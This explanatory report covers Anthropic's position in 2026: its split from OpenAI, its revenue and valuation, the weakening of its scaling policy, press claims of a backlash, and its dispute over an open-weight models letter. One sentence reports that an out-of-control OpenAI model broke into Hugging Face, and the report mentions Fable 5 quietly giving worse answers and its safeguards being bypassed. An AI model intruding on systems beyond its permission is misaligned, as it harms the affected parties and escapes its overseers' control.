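# Anthropic's isolation from rivals, governments and partners before its 2026 share sale

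## Anthropic's business, reputation and ownership before July 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that trains the Claude language models and sells access to them, mainly to businesses. Like OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, it is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president, led the group.

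In late July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a backlash against Anthropic in Silicon Valley. A day later, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as both the world's most valuable startup and its most isolated AI leader. A company can be isolated because it stands alone in a public position, is in open conflict with a government, or is losing partners and customers. Each kind of isolation requires different evidence, and a company can be isolated in one sense while thriving in another.

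### The split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and rose to lead its research, including the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In remarks quoted by Contrary Research, he says that he and a group of colleagues who trusted each other left OpenAI to act on a shared belief. They thought that models would keep improving as they received more computing power, and that this growth needed safety work alongside it because computing power alone does not give a model its values.

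*The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, gives a messier account, in which power and credit mattered as well as safety. In 2017 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, suggested selling artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human abilities, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this close to treason and considered quitting. The next year he agreed to stay if Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. He then learned that Sam Altman, who had taken over the leadership, had told the two men they could fire him. There were also quarrels over who could join the language-model project and who got to meet Barack Obama. In 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of organising complaints to the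 board, in a meeting that ended in shouting.

Late that year Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and would not work with Brockman. In his last weeks he wrote a memo that divided AI companies into "market" companies, which do good by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which research the dangers and opportunities of the technology. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Within weeks the siblings and nearly a dozen colleagues had left.

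The two accounts are compatible, and both come from people with a stake in the story. Hagey's sources were recalling old fights while both companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

### Products and customers

Anthropic's best-known product after the Claude chat assistant is Claude Code, which writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. By October 2025 the company had more than 300,000 business customers, who brought in about 80% of its revenue, according to a feature on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). By February 2026 more than 500 of them were spending over $1 million a year.

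Huxiu traces this focus partly to Amodei's belief that consumer apps funded by advertising must maximise the time people spend in them, as social media had done. Money also mattered. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, whereas OpenAI had started in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. Once ChatGPT had won over the public, competing directly for consumers looked unwise. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX "thanks largely to its early focus on enterprise customers".

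Claude is a closed model, which customers can use only through a service run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners. Anthropic can therefore charge for each use, refuse a customer, block certain requests or switch a model off. The maker of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Open-weight models are cheaper and more flexible for users, as Axios explains, but harder to control after release because the maker cannot recall the copies. Chinese developers dominate the category. OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, depend on selling access to closed models.

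Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can copy some of its abilities through distillation. They send the model a great many questions, collect the answers and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but disputes arise when they distil a competitor's.

### The industry's ethical voice

Anthropic built its reputation on safety partly by publishing research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and on ways to prevent misuse. In an interview that Huxiu cites, Amodei said that Anthropic had a working language model before ChatGPT appeared and held it back to avoid starting a race, a decision he called very costly. The company also publishes the rules it trains Claude to follow, which it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) sets out the company's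 reasons as well as its rules, and says Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which for now means not undermining appropriate human oversight.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. In an ordinary American corporation, stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must balance those interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

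On its own, this form gives the public no means of holding directors to the balance. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023 when it described its remedy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose new trustees in consultation with it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove some of the directors, at first one of five, then two, then three. In the spring of 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority.

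The trust picks directors but does not run the company, and Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company settled the founders' own votes separately, at the time of its share sale. The structure legally allows the board to take positions that cost the company money, but does not dictate which ones.

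On 8 February 2026, less than a month after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran its own ads around the Super Bowl. In one, a man asks an AI therapist how to talk to his mother and gets sensible advice, until the therapist starts to promote a dating site for meeting older women. *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (Harvey, 2026) gives the tagline as "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest". According to Huxiu, he also argued that ads pay for access for people who cannot afford a subscription, while Anthropic sells an expensive product to the rich. Claude also has a free version. The campaign seems to have worked, as Claude rose from 41st place in the US App Store to the top ten.

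The ads were part of a brand strategy that, Hagey reported, was known inside Anthropic as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Amodei had likened OpenAI and other competitors, when talking to colleagues, to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. He may well believe this, but the strategy implied that rivals were unhealthy, and it is not surprising that they resented it. At a summit in New Delhi that February, India's prime minister had the technology leaders on stage join hands, but Altman and Amodei would not take each other's.

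Even so, the two companies had at times run safety tests on each other's models before release, as Goldman noted in the same article.

### The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's best credential among people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model passed a set level of capability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, Anthropic would need stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If it could not put them in place in time, it would pause. No company had published such a framework before. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

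On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause from its policy. TIME reported that the company was scrapping the policy's "central pledge", a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee proper safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company with a weak case to put to governments and other companies. Policy in Washington had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And no single company could put the strictest protections in place. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME, in remarks relayed by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

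Under the new version, Anthropic promised to keep the protections it already had. It moved the more demanding ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it would "strive to advance" but would not carry out alone. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as not binding. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

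Judging by the old footnotes, Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund note that the first version already had an exception for extreme emergencies. The second widened it, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. Their first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative". After a closer reading, they thought it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it would not keep in practice, though they still expected the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They also noted that Anthropic would still largely be assessing itself, and that some people had lost trust in it because it had let them believe a conditional promise was binding.

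That last complaint is hard to answer because Anthropic's leaders had cited the promise for years as proof that they would resist commercial pressure, and they withdrew it before it had ever required a pause. Critics raised the episode again later in the year.

### From darling to "most valuable startup"

None of this slowed the business. By April Anthropic was an "AI darling" that had "never been more valuable or more vulnerable", according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms for military use had won it admirers among safety advocates and critics of President Trump, and Claude briefly topped the US App Store. But developers complained that its models had got worse, usage limits had tightened and Claude Code had disappeared from some users' $20-a-month plans. Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos, a model it had kept from general release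 because of the model's hacking ability.

Investors were less troubled. They valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*. The valuation was $183 billion when Fortune (2026) profiled the company that December, and $380 billion in February 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*). On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, or $900 billion before the new money. Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon. In the same post the company listed recent deals for computing capacity with Amazon, with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, and with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Google and SpaceX were therefore both suppliers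 to Anthropic and direct competitors.

Anthropic also put its run-rate revenue above $47 billion. A run rate scales recent revenue, usually a month's, up to a full year. If Anthropic used a monthly basis, $47 billion would mean about $3.9 billion in one month. The result depends on the calculation method. Goldman reported that OpenAI multiplies its last four weeks of revenue by twelve, which gave $25 billion at the end of February, and that using the latest week alone would have given closer to $30 billion.

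The May funding round made Anthropic the most valuable AI startup, at $965 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*. OpenAI's last valuation, from March, was $852 billion, according to a CNBC figure cited by Make Tech Easier. SpaceX, also a startup, was worth more. "Startup" here means a company whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so its valuation comes from occasional funding rounds. SpaceX stopped being one on 12 June, its first day of trading, which Gioino (2026) covered for Fortune. It had sold shares at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and closed the day at $2.1 trillion, according to To Vima's *SpaceX, Now Worth $2.1 Trillion, Pulls Off Goldilocks Debut*. Anthropic then became the most valuable startup of any kind, at less than half SpaceX's value. It had already begun preparing to go public. On 1 June it confidentially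 filed a draft prospectus, the document a company must lodge with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

The disputes of 2026 ran alongside this rise. Axios and The Next Web's *Anthropic is alone in every AI policy fight. It’s winning anyway* drew several of them together at the end of July:

- 8 February: the Super Bowl advertisements against OpenAI.
- 24 February: the end of the promise to pause.
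- Late February: the Pentagon's move to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security.
- April: developers' complaints about Claude's quality, limits and pricing.
- June: US export controls, which limit who abroad may receive a technology, on its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- By July: accusations of distillation against Chinese labs, and counter-accusations over pirated books.
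- By July: strained relations with business partners.
- 25–26 July: an open letter in defence of open-weight models, without Anthropic's signature.

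## What the Wall Street Journal and Axios reported, and on what evidence

### The Journal's "backlash"

The Wall Street Journal published "A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley" on 28 July 2026. Startup founders, software executives and AI researchers told the paper they were turning to cheaper models after watching Anthropic release tools that competed with other companies' products. Their main example was Claude Design, released in April, which some people saw as aimed at Figma, a design-software company and Anthropic partner. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, had complained at an industry event that Anthropic was not consistently candid. Sarah Sachs, head of AI at the note-taking company Notion, who was also there, thought some companies "might have been overly trusting". The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) retold the article at length in *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮*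 (2026), and Antipov's *Партнер сегодня — конкурент завтра. Кремниевая долина решила прекратить фокусы Anthropic* (2026) gave Russian readers much the same account.

Competition was one of several complaints about Anthropic. Researchers objected that Fable 5 had at first given worse answers to some questions about AI development without notice to users. Companies with sensitive data disliked Anthropic's new rule of keeping Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, and some feared the data would help it build rival products. Critics, including some government officials, suspected Anthropic of warning about open-weight models to hold back competitors that could reduce its revenue.

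Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, made that last charge on the record. He admired Anthropic's products but thought its safety claims did not stand up to scrutiny. He said the company was creating a public scare and that the fear gave it "leverage to get regulations done in their favor". This is usually called regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors rather than the public from harm. *Silicon Valley Turns on Anthropic as Safety Rhetoric Clashes With Commercial Ambition*, an article on the trade site Techstrong.ai, contains the English wording of his remarks.

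Mark Suman, who runs the AI productivity startup Maple, accused Anthropic of a double standard for objecting to distillation when it had distilled "the entire Internet without paying royalties". He used the term loosely, since people, not a stronger model, wrote most of the internet, but his complaint about using other people's work without paying does not depend on the word.

Among the outsiders quoted, only Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, sided with Anthropic. He called the worries about releasing frontier models openly "real and widely shared". Bryan said that users immediately strip the safety limits from any open model, and that nobody can recall a model once it is released. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had to restrict its models to keep foreign adversaries from using them in ways that created serious security risks. The spokesperson also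 said that employees could not read the stored conversations and that Anthropic had promised not to train new models on them. The storage rule applied only to Fable and Mythos.

The Journal also reported a fear among technologists and policymakers that Anthropic and OpenAI would end up dividing the AI market between them. The chief executive of Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, helped organise a protest in San Francisco on 25 July that was mainly about this fear. "The frontier labs are hoarding intelligence," said Mahesh Lambe, an AI researcher who took part. The complaint doesn't fit a headline about Anthropic well, because it applies just as much to OpenAI, and an out-of-control OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face. People also don't usually worry that a company will take over a market if they think its customers are leaving.

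### Who was speaking, and what they sell

凤凰网's account names six people from outside Anthropic. Field, Sachs and Suman all work for software businesses, and Anthropic already had a product competing with Figma. Partners know best how Anthropic treats them, but they also gain if buyers grow wary of it. There is good evidence that Field made his remark, because Upstarts Media had reported it in April and confirmed it with two people who were in the room. Lambe complained about frontier labs in general. The two academics, Misra and Bryan, disagreed with each other.

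The claim that matters most for Anthropic's business, that companies were moving to cheaper models, came from unnamed founders and executives. 凤凰网's account omits how many of them the paper interviewed, what they had been spending on Claude and whether they had stopped. Neither that account nor Antipov's version mentions a cancelled contract. Neither compares attitudes to Anthropic with attitudes to OpenAI, so a reader cannot tell whether these founders trusted Anthropic less than its main rival or had grown wary of both.

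Developers also had reasons unrelated to trust in Anthropic for trying open-weight models. The technology publication The Information reported that developers liked models that were cheaper and that the government would find hard to take away. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said his company was holding its AI spending flat while usage rose, partly by experimenting with models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot.

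*Silicon Valley Turns on Anthropic as Safety Rhetoric Clashes With Commercial Ambition* has the same quotations as the Journal's article, so it does not independently confirm them. It adds emailed comments from software executives, who had products of their own to sell. Matt Darrow, whose company Vivun makes AI for sales teams, thought Anthropic did not understand how salespeople work. Tim Leehealey, a co-founder of Strike48, gave the only hard number. He said Anthropic had cost the company $30,000 a day for a period, after it raised prices on the older models that Strike48 had standardised on. Tom Siebel of C3.ai credited Anthropic with "unlimited pricing power", which does not suggest that customers were deserting it. Ashish Nagar of LevelAI thought the industry was realising that model providers are competitors, and that every company should be able to replace any model it uses, advice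 that would apply equally to OpenAI's customers.

### Axios's "lonely island"

Axios published "Anthropic's lonely island" on 29 July. It called Anthropic "isolated" and said the company had cast itself as a "moral conscience", while the Journal wrote of a "backlash". The Journal's reporters had interviewed people, whereas Axios relied on public events and statements, which anyone can check. When Axios asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to a blog post that Amodei had already published.

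Axios described a company "growing isolated across nearly every major policy fight". Its lead example was the open letter on open-weight models, which Google and OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not. Its next example was military use. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February, and on 24 July Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter". On safety rules, Anthropic had pushed for regulation harder than any other lab, yet it disputed the seriousness of a security flaw the White House had found, and export controls on its models followed. The last dispute was over distillation. Critics thought Anthropic was badly placed to accuse Chinese labs of copying because it had just paid $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books.

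Anthropic was not alone on every issue. OpenAI, its biggest rival, had also warned against distillation, and the Trump administration's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency viewed Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual-property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). That article appeared a week before "Anthropic's lonely island" and described the two companies as "aligning" in Washington to warn policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter, leaving Anthropic as the only company that had not.

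It seems more likely that OpenAI's position allowed for both than that it changed its mind in those few days. Its spokesperson had already told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" while asking for a national framework to evaluate new models. Either way, one signature explains much of the difference between "unite" and "alone". Axios partly acknowledged this, observing that Anthropic was more confrontational than OpenAI even where the two were not far apart in their ideas or their business. Axios also reported that, on what it called Anthropic's top concern, the company had joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies that week in asking Washington to help develop tools to deliberately slow frontier development.

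Axios set out the case against its own headline under the label "Reality check". It said that Anthropic's models led most independent benchmarks and that business customers were still paying premium prices despite complaints about cost and restrictions. It called Anthropic's position "arguably the strongest of any AI lab in the world". The article mentions strained relations with partners without naming any.

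Axios ended with a theory that the same caution and refusal to bend had produced both Anthropic's isolation and its lead. The theory may be right, but Axios's only evidence was that the two coincided. The Next Web repeated the theory, crediting Axios and adding no reporting of its own. Its headline changed Axios's "nearly every" policy fight to "every".

### Three meanings of "isolated"

Much of the disagreement about whether Anthropic was isolated is about what "isolated" means. In one sense, a company is isolated when no comparable company shares its public position. The evidence for this is signatures and official statements, but a missing signature shows only that a company did not sign, and the answer depends on which companies count as comparable. Axios compared Anthropic with the other frontier labs, a group so small that a single decision by OpenAI could change the answer. Its article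 supports calling Anthropic isolated in this sense on the open letter, but not on distillation. The Journal also supports this description on the letter, reporting that Anthropic was one of the few well-known AI companies that had not backed it.

Open conflict with a government is different from isolation, and the evidence for it comes from orders, lawsuits and officials' statements. A company can fight Washington with the support of most of its industry, as Anthropic did in March, according to El Cronista's *Grieta tecnológica*. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Microsoft and trade groups representing Apple, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Google wrote to President Trump or signed legal briefs in its support. Four months later, Microsoft signed the open letter that Anthropic refused to sign. Axios had strong evidence of conflict with the US government in the blacklisting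 and the export controls. The Journal's evidence was thinner, mainly officials' suspicions about Anthropic's motives.

Complaints are poor evidence that a company is losing partners or customers, because customers who resent a supplier often keep paying it, especially if they think its product is the best available. Stronger evidence would be cancelled contracts, falling revenue or a shrinking share of customers' spending. The Journal came closest by citing founders who had turned to cheaper models, but a company can add a second supplier without dropping the first. Axios reported evidence against such a loss.

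### Earlier versions of the story

In May, the London business newspaper City AM had already run a column arguing that Anthropic had squandered its goodwill. In *Claude was the nice guy of AI*, Lewis Liu, the founder of an AI startup, described four things that had happened within 24 hours. The technology chief of a large financial institution was terrified that Claude would "devour all of us", and the institution was considering alternatives. A senior executive at a venture capital firm with a large stake in Anthropic could not stand what the executive called its hypocrisy. A friend choosing between jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI picked OpenAI because at least "you know where they stand". Liu's own startup decided to rely less on Claude.

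The friend's choice is a direct comparison with OpenAI, which the July coverage lacked, but it is only one person's choice. Liu's startup is a more informative example because Liu explained the decision. Customers had complained that its AI agents were slow and inconsistent, and the company traced the trouble to delays, outages and what it saw as a decline in Claude's answers. It responded to this poor service by adding models from OpenAI and Google while keeping Claude, and resolved never to depend on a single provider again.

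Liu also said that weekly installs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had risen from about 6 million to 86 million in one week, while those of Claude Code fell from about 12 million to 7 million. These figures are weak evidence that anyone switched, because a tool's real users do not multiply fourteenfold in a week and Liu acknowledged that accounting methods had influenced the figures.

The June version, an opinion piece in Semafor, blamed Anthropic's conflicts with the Trump administration on the way the company talked. Amodei had said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which some officials saw as stoking fear of the technology. Anthropic had emphasized its safety testing so heavily when it released Fable 5 that the government was surprised when someone bypassed the model's safeguards. The columnist thought Anthropic shared much of the administration's economic outlook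 and could have compromised each time.

This explanation fits the remarks about jobs better than it fits the Pentagon dispute. The columnist argued that the dispute was theoretical because the military had no legal authority to carry out mass surveillance of Americans anyway. If so, the Pentagon could have accepted the restriction without giving up much, but it did not. Semafor also noted that Amodei had joined Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at a lunch with world leaders during the G7 summit that week, and that Trump had said talks about restoring Anthropic's models were "going fine", so the two sides were still negotiating despite a real conflict.

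### The August profile of Dario Amodei

In August The Information published "How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley", by Cory Weinberg, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati. The reporters talked to investors in Anthropic, current and former employees, and people who had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. A Chinese translation followed on 9 August in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026).

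At a meeting of investors and advisers earlier in the year, a director suggested that Anthropic promote the benefits of AI, in areas such as drug discovery, as Microsoft and Facebook had promoted themselves in their boom years. Amodei refused. "The stakes here are more existential," he said, according to The Information's account from a person present. During the World Cup in July, the company instead ran a television advertisement that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

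Some investors privately told the reporters that Amodei's campaign for stricter regulation was hurting both Anthropic and the industry, and several said they had almost no influence over him. Others complained that he would not listen even to experienced technology leaders about serious threats to the company, such as the fight with the Pentagon. Before investing, one investor had written down as a risk that Amodei did not really care about making money. A fund manager who had met with Anthropic wished he would stop frightening everyone. According to 凤凰网's translation, a single major investor, whom the reporters did not name, thought Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. A former OpenAI executive compared OpenAI's safety team to a priesthood.

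These complaints deserve some weight. Shareholders have little to gain from criticizing a chief executive shortly before the company sells shares to the public, although some may have hoped that a newspaper story would move him where private advice had not. They mostly described personal isolation. Hardly any of the Anthropic insiders and associates the reporters interviewed could name an important influence on Amodei beyond his sister, the other five co-founders and his wife, Camilla Clark. Such isolation might well lead a company into avoidable fights, but it is very different from losing backers, and the investors who complained stood to make a great deal of money from Anthropic.

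The people who spoke on the record had clearer allegiances. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist with no investment in Anthropic, called its conduct the most aggressive regulatory capture he had seen. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a political group that Anthropic funds, thought the critics were jealous and described Amodei as highly principled. The profile also reported that the chief executives of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta had directly or indirectly criticized Amodei, including for his pessimism about AI and his warnings about open models. All four companies had signed the July letter, so their leaders' criticism is further evidence that Anthropic stood apart on open-weight models, though these leaders were not disinterested.

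Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on corporate governance, focused more on Anthropic's need for money. He pointed out that Anthropic depends on expensive chips and data centres, so it must keep investors satisfied to keep raising funds, and this gives them a great deal of power over it. He wondered what would happen once the share price fell.

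## Signed letters and public statements on open-weight models

In July 2026, Axios's lead example of Anthropic's isolation was the company's refusal to sign a letter prompted by fear that Washington would ban Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic also opposed such a ban.

### Kimi K3 and the startups' letter

On 16 July the Beijing developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Within a week a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling the model from Anthropic's Fable.

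According to PPC Land's summary of a 20 July Axios report, officials had previously considered and abandoned several plans to restrict such models. The Commerce Department had thought about adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have barred American companies from dealing with them without a licence. The White House had considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but Kimi K3 and some departures from the White House had since shifted the balance towards restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was now talking about sanctions.

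Startups organised first, through the newly formed Little Tech Association. On 22 July it wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. It asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* described the letters as the startup community's first coordinated effort on the issue. In *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, Constantin (2026) reported the founders' warning that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the founders named both labs, their appeal does not show whether Anthropic was more isolated than its main rival.

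On 29 July, Senator Tom Cotton's office released a letter to Lutnick warning that Chinese open-weight models had become dominant. Cotton cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models.

### How the open letter gathered its names

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, although Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it. The first version (Nvidia, 2026) has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That afternoon Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the most prominent companies missing.

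OpenAI and Google signed the next day, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, and SpaceX joined the same weekend. IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) reported 50 signatories by 26 July. By 28 July there were 77. PPC Land wrongly dates all 77 to 24 July, since Nvidia's copy from that day lists only 25. Willison counted 235 on 2 August. A day later the total had passed 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

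Amazon's signature is perhaps the most telling. On 26 July IT之家 relayed Forbes's explanation that neither Amazon nor Anthropic had signed because Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor. Two days later Amazon had signed, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's largest investor had therefore publicly taken a position that Anthropic would not. But signing didn't require Amazon to withdraw money or computing capacity, so this is evidence about the companies' public positions, not their partnership.

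Nobody softened the text to attract later signatories. Nvidia's first copy and Microsoft's later one differ by little more than a hyphen. OpenAI, which sells mostly closed models, therefore signed a statement that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe".

Other large technology companies, such as Apple, Oracle and Salesforce, are also missing from the list Microsoft published in August. Anthropic's absence is more significant because it is a frontier lab and because Amodei explained which parts of the letter he rejected.

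### What the signatories asked for

The signatories compare open-weight models to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs most of the internet. They argue that organisations can build on these models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. More developers can then compete, and customers are less likely to be locked into one provider.

They ask Washington to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". On distillation, they want targeted legal and commercial remedies against unlawful copying rather than sweeping limits on a technique developers use every day.

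The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model's weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders of computer systems need comparably strong models. They also argue that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build better safeguards.

Shepard (2026) noticed that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, even though the threat to Chinese models had prompted it. It also does not mention chip exports, biological weapons or mandatory testing. The signatories do not say which restrictions would be premature or whether any model could be too dangerous to release, and none of them promises to publish a model's weights. TechRadar judged the letter vague enough to read in several ways. That vagueness probably helped it attract signatories, since a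 company could sign without changing what it sold or which policies it supported.

### Amodei's post of 27 July

On the Monday after the letter appeared, Anthropic published Amodei's reply. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

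Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain lasting military superiority or repress its own people. Whether a model's weights are open hardly affects this danger. He pointed out that the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

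He was also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves might have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights could increase the risk, because developers can't easily guard or monitor a model that runs on other people's computers, and can't withdraw it. But he did not think stopping American companies from using such models would help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and denied that this had ever been his goal.

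Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American labs without them.
- **Distillation.** The government should deter industrial-scale copying. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese labs partly evade the chip controls. Amodei thought it could bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
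- **Testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. To be effective the testing would need to be global and include China, which he thought might agree because it too has an interest in preventing AI-designed biological weapons.

According to PPC Land, Anthropic explained in a footnote why it wanted government help with distillation. The company bans the accounts it catches, but often identifies them only after much of the copying has happened, and the operators use large numbers of fake accounts.

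### Where the letter and the post conflict

| Question | Signatories' letter | Amodei's post | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Washington ban open-weight models? | No | No, not as a category | None |
| Do they widen access, competition and customer control? | Yes | Yes, though he limits the point on competition to "some use cases" | Very little |
| What should happen about distillation? | Targeted remedies for unlawful copying; no sweeping limits | The same remedies, plus government action to deter large operations | Mostly one of emphasis |
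| Should the US sell advanced chips to China? | No mention | No | None in the text, though Nvidia sells such chips |
| Should safety testing be mandatory? | No mention; favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" | Yes, before release, for all sufficiently capable models | Potentially large |
| Does openness make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because many researchers can examine the models | Not necessarily | Direct |
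| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | Defenders need comparable models | Not necessarily; the opposite is at least as likely | Direct |

The two sides therefore agreed on the question before Washington. SiliconANGLE described both Anthropic and Nvidia in one headline as opponents of blanket bans. Amodei named only the last two rows as disagreements, and both are claims about the effects of open weights rather than government policy.

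Testing could matter more in practice. If a closed model fails a safety test, its developer can add filters or limit who may use it, but users of an open model can remove such protections. A strict testing rule could therefore block the release of the most capable open models without banning open models outright. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails, and his critics' fears depend largely on that. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

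Other companies that supported testing still signed the letter. On 14 July Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen standards body to test frontier models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become binding rules, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Google signed the letter eleven days later. OpenAI had also asked for a national framework to evaluate new models. Anthropic's refusal to sign was much more unusual among the frontier labs than its policy.

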